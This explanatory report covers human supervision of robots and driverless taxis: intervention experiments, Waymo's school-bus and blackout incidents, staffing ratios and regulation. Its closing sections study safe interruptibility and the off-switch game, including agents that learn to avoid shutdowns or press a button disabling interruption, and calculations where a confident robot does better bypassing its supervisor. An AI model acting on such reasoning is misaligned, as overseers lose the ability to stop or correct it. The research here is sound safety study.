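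The team also replayed 40 moments in a simulator, once with help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95 per cent confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). An ordinary log of interventions cannot provide this comparison. However, the helper was a computer model based on the 27 people in the tunnel experiment, and it answered every alert immediately.

In a physical test, 20 people each supervised a four-legged Spot robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it had detected. In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, fixed rules triggered an alert when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, the trained program controlled when the robot sent alerts.

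| Result per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored, m² | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The trained program led to more exploration with fewer interruptions. A person supervised every session of the physical test, so it measures the benefit of better requests, not of supervision as a whole. The share of successful alerts may overstate the benefit of help, since a robot that makes progress after receiving help might have done so anyway.

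### Corrections that make things worse

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied what people do after they take over. Eight people familiar with remote control watched a simulated robot arm learn three handling tasks and steered it when it seemed to be failing. The researchers had separately trained a program to do each task well, and used it to estimate how close each action brought the arm to finishing.

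The participants sensibly tended to step in when the arm had stopped making progress, but their actions were better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the arm was further from finishing at the end than at the beginning.

The scoring was probably too harsh on some participants. If a participant grasped an object from the left and the trained program favored the right, the action could score badly even though it worked. Steering a gripper with a hand controller is also much harder than pressing a stop button. A supervisor who can only stop a machine, start it or send it to a safe position has fewer ways to help or to make matters worse.

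### The school bus in Austin

No comparable experiment on driverless taxis appears to be public, so much of the evidence comes from individual incidents. The best documented occurred at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car without passengers approached a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were extended, and state law required approaching drivers to stop. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened next.

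1. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

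There was no crash. Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles, presumably driven by people, so a human driver in the Waymo car might have made the same mistake. But the agent had a specific question to answer, and the car had already correctly stopped.

The agent's answer was plainly wrong, but the preliminary account does not show whether it caused the traffic violation. It did if the car would otherwise have waited until the stop arms folded in. However, the car might have driven on even without an answer. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because of a software defect. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the defect could make cars pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping for it.

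It also doesn't explain why the agent answered "No". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suggested that the agent may have had no American driving licence or may have received outdated information over a slow connection. Both seem unlikely. Waymo's agents without American licences generally work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The stop arms were out throughout the exchange, so a picture delayed by half a second would still have shown them, if it was clear enough.

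The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It has also looked into other Waymo cars that passed school buses in Austin, including one on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, or 2027 at the earliest. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, also roughly estimated that Waymo's cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers.

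In November 2026, the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations occurred after the company said it had finished updating the software. Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars, but in Atlanta, as Koopman notes, reports depended on someone seeing the car.

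Remote staff can also be useful after an accident. A Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour near a school in Santa Monica, California, braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote agent then called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb. The agent could not have prevented the collision, so a measure that counted only prevented collisions would leave out this help.

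### What the taxi companies disclose

A single wrong answer is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the agents answer. In an investigation, Senator Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how often their remote staff intervene, and none disclosed it. His office argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles are.

The companies replied that their vehicles can perform all driving tasks safely without remote assistance and would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin incident shows that a car can follow bad advice, but it doesn't show how often the software rejects such advice. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

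Markey is right that the companies should publish how often their cars request help. The figure would show how much they depend on remote staff, but not whether the staff improve the result. A company whose cars request help often may just be more cautious. Many of Waymo's requests also have no effect on the driving, because the software resolves the question before the agent answers.

The companies disclosed more about latency, though not all gave figures. The table lists the one-way delays, in milliseconds, from the report by Markey's office, with a dash where the report has no figure.

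| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 | – |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Waymo argued that network infrastructure matters more than distance. Markey's office pointed out that the delay to Waymo's centres abroad is two-thirds longer than to its American ones. It also criticised the lack of a common limit on delay, which in effect lets each company decide how much is safe.

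These differences matter most for remote driving, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels seven metres in 500 milliseconds, May Mobility's worst case. In remote assistance, cutting the delay by a tenth of a second makes little difference when an answer takes five seconds, and it doesn't correct a wrong answer. Markey's office notes that no research or federal standard has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous. The error rate of the agents' answers would be more informative than latency, but the office's report doesn't give it.

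### Data that would measure the effect

To measure whether its remote staff help, a company would need to record what the vehicle was going to do before each intervention, what the person ordered or advised, what the vehicle then did, and the outcome. It would also need the total number of runs or hours driven, and a random sample of runs without any intervention. Without that sample, the company would know when staff helped or disrupted a run, but not when they missed a chance to help.

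Waymo may already have some of this information. When its software resolves a question before the agent answers, the company could keep the agent's late answer and compare it and the software's decision with what was really on the road, to see which was right more often. But this comparison would probably make the software look better than it is, because it would leave out the harder scenes that the software could not resolve in time.

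Companies can measure agents' mistakes by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' ordinary work. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. If agents saw 1,000 recorded school buses with their stop arms out and answered "No" to 20 of them, their error rate for that question would be 2 per cent. The company could then test whether a clearer picture or a second opinion reduced it.

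The most convincing test is a randomised trial, in which machines are assigned at random to receive help or not. This is acceptable where waiting does no harm, for example when an empty driverless taxi cannot find its way out of a quiet car park. If 60 per cent of such taxis get out within five minutes without help and 70 per cent with it, a trial with about 350 taxis in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

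Randomised trials are far less practical for rare accidents. If one request in 10,000 ended in a collision without help and one in 20,000 with it, the company would need about 470,000 requests in each group. It would also have to withhold help that might prevent an injury. For dangerous situations, engineers can instead replay the recorded scene in a simulator without the person's answer, much as the tunnel experiment did with waypoints. But the simulated drivers and pedestrians have to react realistically to a car that behaves differently from the one in the recording. Engineers can partly check this by comparing the simulator's predictions with the outcomes of real runs.

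## How many machines one person can supervise

A person who supervises a single reliable machine has little to do for most of the shift, so companies usually give each supervisor several. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without performance falling. Fan-out depends mainly on how long each machine can work alone and how much of the supervisor's time it takes when it needs help.

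### The basic ratio

Olsen and Goodrich proposed the usual formula in 2003, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on robot swarms. Neglect time (NT) is how long a supervisor can expect to ignore a machine before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor then needs to deal with it. Each machine goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and occupies the supervisor for IT, so

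fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

Suppose a warehouse robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. In each ten-minute cycle the supervisor can help ten robots in turn, so the fan-out is 10. An engineer could raise the fan-out to 19 either by doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or by halving the interaction time to 30 seconds.

Researchers also measure robot attention demand, the share of a person's time that one robot takes up (*Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR*, 2023). Fan-out is 1 divided by this share. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) reported a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. The planning robot therefore took up about 43 per cent of a person's time, and the other about 60 per cent.

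The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time. In practice two or three may need it at once, and all but one must wait. The table shows results from a standard queueing model of the warehouse example, in which working times average nine minutes, help times average one minute, and both vary randomly.

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait for help | Time each robot spends working |
|---|---|---|---|
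| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds | 86% |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 75% |
| 15 | 98% | 5 minutes 18 seconds | 59% |

A robot that never had to wait for help would work 90 per cent of the time. With ten robots, the supervisor is free for about ten minutes in every hour, yet each robot waits two minutes on average for one minute of help.

### Waiting and regaining awareness

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula. A drone may have to wait because its supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the supervisor, having just switched to it, works out what it was doing. If WT is the total waiting time per cycle, then

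fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

Without waiting, this gives the same result as the basic ratio. In the warehouse example, one minute of waiting per cycle cuts the fan-out from 10 to 5.5.

Cummings and Mitchell applied the correction to a simulation of several identical, independent drones. The predicted number of drones per person fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because of delays from lost situation awareness. Even when the drones were highly automated and people intervened only in exceptional cases, these delays reduced the prediction by 36 per cent.

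The correction is rather crude. The supervisor has to spend time working out what a drone was doing, whereas time in a queue is lost only to the drone. The queue also grows with the number of drones, so a planner needs to know the fleet size before calculating the maximum. This makes the formula more useful for checking a proposed fleet than for choosing its size.

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets, counts the time needed to regain awareness as part of the interaction. In three pilot studies, replanning a drone's route took about 51 seconds, manual control about 38 (including five to regain awareness), and launching a recharged drone about five. A drone needed one of these interactions every 263 seconds on average, and about half of them were launches. These figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12, depending on how the other half divides between replanning and manual control.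 Because manual control is piloting, the result does not apply directly to people who only supervise.

Designers can also shorten the time a supervisor needs to understand the situation after switching machines. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that describes what a driverless vehicle is planning and rates how urgently it needs intervention. Another approach is to divide the work. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a fleet manager watches many vehicles for abnormalities and passes problems to remote operators, who each deal with one vehicle at a time. The remote operators still have to understand a new scene for each problem, but they don't have to watch the fleet at the same time.

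### Measured limits

Older experiments often found limits of around ten robots per operator. Olsen and Wood reported that the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots.

These limits depend heavily on the task. Giving each robot its own destination is twice as much work with twice as many robots, but giving a whole swarm a single command takes about the same time for 200 robots as for 20. In some tasks in the 2014 swarm experiments, performance did not level off.

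One person can also supervise more robots when each needs less help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot needed in four handling tasks. The robot needed 21 seconds of intervention in about 41 minutes of the task that was easiest to supervise, and 42 seconds in about 23 minutes of the most demanding one. At those rates, ten robots would keep one person busy for between 8.5 and 31 per cent of the time. The basic ratio would allow between 30 and 120 robots per person, but nobody ran that many, and according to the paper, its averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

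*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) compared one person guiding robots through 20 cluttered scenes one at a time with one person guiding four robots at once. At the maximum of five minutes per scene, guiding them one at a time would take 100 minutes of the person's time, and guiding four at once would take 25. With four at once, planning took slightly longer and the robots succeeded somewhat less often.

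Researchers have asked how many road vehicles one person can manage but have not settled on a number. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) therefore tested how one operator handles parallel requests from several vehicles.

### A shared pool of staff

Waymo's remote assistants answer requests from a common pool, so a queue describes their work better than fan-out does. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for its 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That count includes the Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 were free for ordinary questions. The fleet has since grown, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported an expansion to 15 American cities, but no newer staffing figure appears to be public.

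A commentary on the website Human Progress (2026) concludes from these numbers that the cars handle the vast majority of situations on their own. That is right for an average hour, because 70 agents can give 3,000 cars an average of at most 1.4 minutes of attention each. The ratio does not show what happens when many cars need help at once.

Waymo does not publish its request rate, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose every car sends one request an hour and each request takes an agent one minute. The fleet then sends 50 requests a minute, which keeps 50 of the 70 agents busy on average. Under the standard queueing model, about one request in 200 would have to wait. If each agent instead served only a fixed group of 43 cars, requests would wait about two minutes on average, because one agent could be overloaded while others sat idle.

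This advantage disappears once demand exceeds the capacity of the whole pool. If every car sends three requests an hour, 150 arrive each minute. The agents can answer 70, so the backlog grows by 80 a minute. Cars that stand still while they wait send no new requests, which slows the growth. The backlog levels off when 1,400 cars are moving, because they send 70 requests a minute, as many as the agents can answer. The other 1,600 are stationary, and each request waits about 22 minutes.

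The pool of agents available for a given request is also smaller than the total staff, because Waymo's agents answer only the types of request they are certified to handle. If only 30 of the 70 were certified for questions about traffic lights, a surge in those questions would overload them while the other 40 had time to spare.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. During the blackout, cars that had sent a request waited for the reply, some of them at the junction.

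The main records of that day are two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service. Waymo (2026) described its fleet's operations, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) described the effects on the city.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights fail; Waymo's cars cope without notable problems for several hours |
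| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
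| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the removal of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo taxis operated in the area affected by the blackout. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, but some cars stopped more than once, and some stops were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers. Accounts of the blackout often exaggerate the number of stranded cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled.

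In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders retrieved the rest by hand, at least 63 according to SFCTA, although some of those cars were already parked out of the way. The 96 per cent figure does not account for how long cars blocked traffic, so a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off counts as resolved. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

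SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. The city considers these numbers undercounts because its staff had more urgent work than reporting incidents.

The telephone line for first responders was also overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had already made five calls without an effective response during another city emergency on 8 June 2025, and Waymo addressed that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

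Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was much smaller. Its cars still crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that Saturday.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If all 7,000 crossings had taken place between noon and the suspension of service, and each had needed a one-minute answer, they would have kept only about 20 agents busy on average. The requests must have arrived in bunches, taken much longer than a minute to answer, or gone to only a small group of qualified agents.

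The order in which agents answered requests may also have mattered. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that driverless-car companies may have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when demand exceeds capacity. He noticed that some stranded taxis were blocking others. If car A cannot move until car B does, an agent who answers car A first cannot get it moving. Waymo has not published the data needed to check his suggestion.

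Koopman, the self-driving safety expert, told Fortune that it was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The timeline supports the second claim, because the ambulance and one fire crew met stranded cars during the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. The first claim is harder to accept entirely, because the software was designed to stop and wait for an answer, although this caused trouble only because the company could not answer in time.

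### When every machine needs help at once

Ratios based on average demand assume that machines need help independently of one another. Suppose each of the 829 cars needs an agent for one minute an hour, at unrelated times. About 14 then need help at any moment, and the number almost never exceeds 30. If a third of the cars reach dark junctions within the same minute, 276 more need help at once. The total for the hour rises by only a third, so a company that planned its staffing from hourly totals would barely notice the difference.

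Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Blackouts, floods, earthquakes, network outages and faulty software updates can all affect a whole fleet at the same time. These are also the times when it is most important to keep the city's streets clear.

The easiest remedy is for the cars to send fewer requests. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, and this added context makes the cars ask for confirmation less often. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. But with fewer requests, cars cross more junctions without a human check. That trade-off is probably worthwhile at dark traffic lights, given the thousands of successful crossings, but the setting does not help with a disaster that nobody has prepared for.

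Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had created a triage-type system for operational problems. Triage doesn't let agents answer more requests per minute, but a minute spent moving a car out of an ambulance's way does far more good than one spent checking whether a parked taxi is clean. To rank requests properly, a triage system needs information from outside the car, such as which streets the fire service is using.

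Extra staff can help if they are already trained and can start within minutes. In the invented example, tripled demand would require at least 80 more agents. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, adds staff, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of available taxis. Taking taxis out of service is probably the most dependable of these measures because it reduces demand even if no other staff can be reached, but it works only if the cars can park without help.

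Planners can also limit the demand for remote controllers in advance. *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a way to schedule routes so that the number of vehicles needing a remote controller never exceeds the number of controllers. This suits predictable needs, such as a difficult stretch of road on a delivery route, but it cannot plan for unexpected events such as a blackout.

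These measures would matter less if the cars could wait safely. A taxi that pulls over before asking for confirmation can wait 20 minutes without blocking an ambulance. Smith writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of SAE International's scale rather than level 4. Unlike level 4, level 3 relies on a person as a fallback.

### Rules on staffing and qualifications

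Cummings, who had studied drones' waiting times, said the San Francisco blackout showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States.

California adopted its own rules in April 2026, including licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A January draft, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), distinguishes the two roles much as the industry does and counts giving the vehicle a new goal as assistance. Under the DMV's adopted text, companies must meet the same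 staff requirements whether they are testing or carrying the public.

Other parts of the regulations affect staffing indirectly. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, a rule Waymo would have broken repeatedly on the evening of the blackout. They must also direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The department can restrict the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

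Response times are a better basis for regulation than a fixed ratio, because they measure what the public needs and still apply when demand surges. However, a 30-second limit for answering telephone calls does not ensure that a car waiting at a junction gets an answer equally fast. Such a limit also works only if regulators check compliance during emergencies, when a company is most likely to miss it. SFMTA has asked the state to require companies to draw up emergency plans in consultation with cities, test them in joint exercises and update them as their fleets grow. At its regulator's request, Waymo added information in May 2026 on how it protects riders during operational disruptions, according to CPUC (2026).

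According to Human Progress, China long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 operators on duty instead of 70. The 829 cars in the blackout would have had about 276 operators, enough to answer every stranded car within a few minutes if the staff were qualified and the connections worked. On an ordinary day, nearly all the operators would have been idle, and people who rarely have anything to do are poor at noticing when something happens. A fixed ratio also gives a company no reward for building cars that need less help.

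Companies set most of their own requirements for remote staff. The letters to Senator Markey include these details.

| Company | Driving licence | Working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | American | 12-hour day or night shifts |
| May Mobility | American | Shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Tesla | American, held for at least three years | Typically 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
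| Waymo | American, or Philippine for agents based there | Typically nine-hour shifts |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one, since traffic rules differ. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local American road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. Knowledge of the rules matters when an agent decides whether a car may pass a school bus, but a licence mostly shows that someone can drive. Waymo certifies agents with tests on recorded scenes, which are closer to the actual job.

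Waymo judges its agents by how correct their answers are and how long they take. Both measures are sensible, but they conflict when the queue is long. An agent who spends 30 seconds on each request instead of 60 can serve twice as many cars but may miss a cyclist at the edge of the picture.

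## How interruptions affect machines that learn

If a machine is still learning, a supervisor's intervention can change its behaviour long afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. An order to stop usually reduces its reward, because it cannot finish its job. It may therefore learn to avoid situations where people stop it, even though nobody meant the stop as a punishment.

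### The warehouse robot in the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors, for a reward of 0.6, or fetch boxes from outside, for a reward of 1 because that task is more important. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing for the trip.

Suppose a robot earns 0.6 for sorting indoors and 1 for fetching an item from outside, but earns nothing for a trip if its supervisor shuts it down because of rain. If it rains on half the trips and both jobs take equally long, fetching earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. Unless the robot can detect rain from indoors, it will learn to stay inside on dry days too. The designers rewarded the right things, but the robot learns from the supervisor's interruptions as well as from the task. More generally,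 if a share *q* of trips ends in a shutdown, fetching earns 1 − *q* on average, and the robot gives it up once *q* exceeds 0.4.

The robot could also learn to interfere with the stop. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test problems for learning programs, includes a grid with one square that stops the program half the time. A longer path crosses a button that disables the interruption, and a program that takes this path receives more reward on average.

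Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to correct for interruptions by deleting the interrupted trips from a robot's records is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Suppose supervisors stop the robot whenever it starts to slide on a wet ramp. With those trips deleted, the records contain only trips without a slide, and the ramp appears safe.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the machine's own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Their scheme has three parts:

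- a rule for when an interruption starts, such as a signal from the supervisor's remote control
- an interruption policy, such as stopping or backing away from an edge
- a probability θ that the machine obeys the signal, which must rise towards 1 as learning continues.

A learning machine is safely interruptible if, for any starting rule and any interruption policy, some such sequence of θ still lets it learn the task properly, meaning that its own policy eventually does as well as the best policy for the task without interruptions. The warehouse robot should therefore end up fetching boxes as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

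Whether a machine meets this definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of values *Q(s, a)*. Each value estimates the total reward that will follow if the machine takes action *a* in situation *s*. After every step, the machine moves the value some way towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · (highest Q of any action in the next situation)

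Sarsa: r + γ · (Q of the action the machine actually takes next)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The warehouse robot gets no reward for going outside. Once it is there, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning always uses the higher value, so its estimate for going outside is 1 (ignoring γ), however often it rains. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, which averages 0.5. Since sorting is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

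Sarsa needs only a small change to keep a shutdown from lowering the value it learns for going outside. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, calculates its learning target using an action drawn from the machine's own policy instead of the action that the interruption forced on the machine.

### What the result does not cover

The proof requires the machine to sometimes ignore the stop signal while it is learning, because a machine that people always stop at the same point would never find out what lies beyond it. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions sets the chance of ignoring a signal at *c*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the machine has been in that situation and *c* is a constant no greater than 1. With *c* = 1, the machine would ignore one signal in ten after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. A smaller *c* makes the machine ignore fewer signals but explore more slowly.

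Engineers can fit a hard-wired emergency stop that always works, but they may then lose the guarantee that the machine learns the best policy. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes avoiding this problem by giving the learning program simulated inputs after a stop, in which it appears to carry on working and earning reward. The simulation must be realistic enough that the program learns nothing false from it.

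The guarantee for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assumes a finite number of situations that the machine visits again and again, but a robot with a camera hardly ever receives the same picture twice. Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to a program that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the program itself. This suggests that a highly capable machine could in principle be safely interruptible, but it doesn't provide a method for real robots.

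*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) left open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible. Policy-gradient methods, which engineers often use to train walking robots, adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, these methods are not safely interruptible unmodified, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. When several machines learn together, interrupting one can alter what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to such groups.

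Owners do not always want safe interruptibility. A safely interruptible warehouse robot will keep going out in the rain, and someone will have to keep carrying it back. If the owner would rather it stayed dry, the designers have to include a penalty for getting wet in the reward. A robot that shuts down at two o'clock every night should take the interruption into account and put down its box beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong think that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

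None of this matters for a machine that finishes learning before it starts work, because later interruptions cannot change its policy.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility aims to make a machine indifferent to interruptions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for conditions under which a machine would have a positive reason to accept them. Their model has five premises:

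1. A robot can take an action that is worth an amount *U* to its supervisor. *U* is positive if the action helps and negative if it does harm.
2. The robot's goal is to produce as much value as possible for the supervisor, but it has only probabilities for what *U* might be.
3. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. Switching off is worth 0.
4. If the robot waits, the supervisor either lets it act or switches it off.
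5. The supervisor can judge whether *U* is positive or negative, and decides accordingly.

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two choices. The supervisor allows every helpful action and blocks every harmful one, so a shutdown only prevents actions that are harmful by the robot's own standard. If the robot assigns some probability to both help and harm, waiting is strictly better. This result depends on the link between the supervisor's decision and *U*, because a robot would gain nothing by waiting for a random shutdown, such as one caused by a lightning strike.

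Suppose a driverless truck could take a short cut over ground that may be too soft. The short cut is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the truck simply goes, the average result is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it defers to a supervisor who never makes mistakes, it takes the short cut only when the ground is firm, and the average is 6. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, the average is

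0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is therefore better than acting while *e* is below 0.4. The limit becomes much stricter as the truck becomes more confident.

| Probability that the ground is firm | Acting at once | Deferring, no errors | Deferring pays if errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When gains and losses are equal, the truck does better by deferring as long as the supervisor is wrong less often than the truck would be if it went ahead. The game also assumes that asking causes no loss. If waiting for an answer causes a loss of 1, the limit in the first row falls from 40 to 30 per cent, and in the other two rows the truck should not ask even a perfect supervisor.

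### Mistaken supervisors and mistaken models

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not be able to switch a robot off, such as an unaccompanied toddler being driven to preschool by a driverless car. They assume that other people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer to them than a constant error rate would. Even then, a sufficiently confident robot does better by bypassing a sufficiently unreliable supervisor. Designers cannot solve this simply by making the robot extremely uncertain, because it would become much less useful.

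Even a very low rate of human error can make it better for a machine not to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a robot assistant that can book a hotel for its user or ask first. The robot's estimates of the hotel's value are spread evenly from −10 to 90, so it is 90 per cent confident that the user will like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2 per cent of answers are misleading, the robot does better to book without asking. The truck with the same confidence could tolerate 10 per cent because it would lose as much on soft ground as it would gain on firm ground. The robot loses only 5 on average by booking a bad hotel, but 45 when a good one is wrongly rejected.

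One reply is that a robot should ignore a supervisor who is probably wrong. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that a robot with a correct model of an imperfect supervisor does better by working out what the supervisor wants than by following every order. Neth answers that this result is reassuring only if the robot starts with sensible probabilities. The game was meant to save designers from specifying human preferences exactly, but specifying the right probabilities may be just as hard.

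Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening, in which the robot asks the supervisor but may disregard the answer. Under the usual assumptions of decision theory, a robot that listens loses nothing by asking. Waymo's remote assistance is similar, since the software can reject a human agent's advice. Listening provides the robot with useful information, but the supervisor cannot rely on it to switch the robot off.

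The supervisor may also be right while the robot's model is wrong. Suppose a haul truck's software rates routes by time and fuel but not by the dust that blows into a nearby village. When the controller orders the longer route, the software can only treat the order as a mistake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked such features obeyed too rarely and sometimes did worse than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models had unnecessary features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

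Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few. They also tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether its model could account for them. If the model could not, the robot kept obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were missing.

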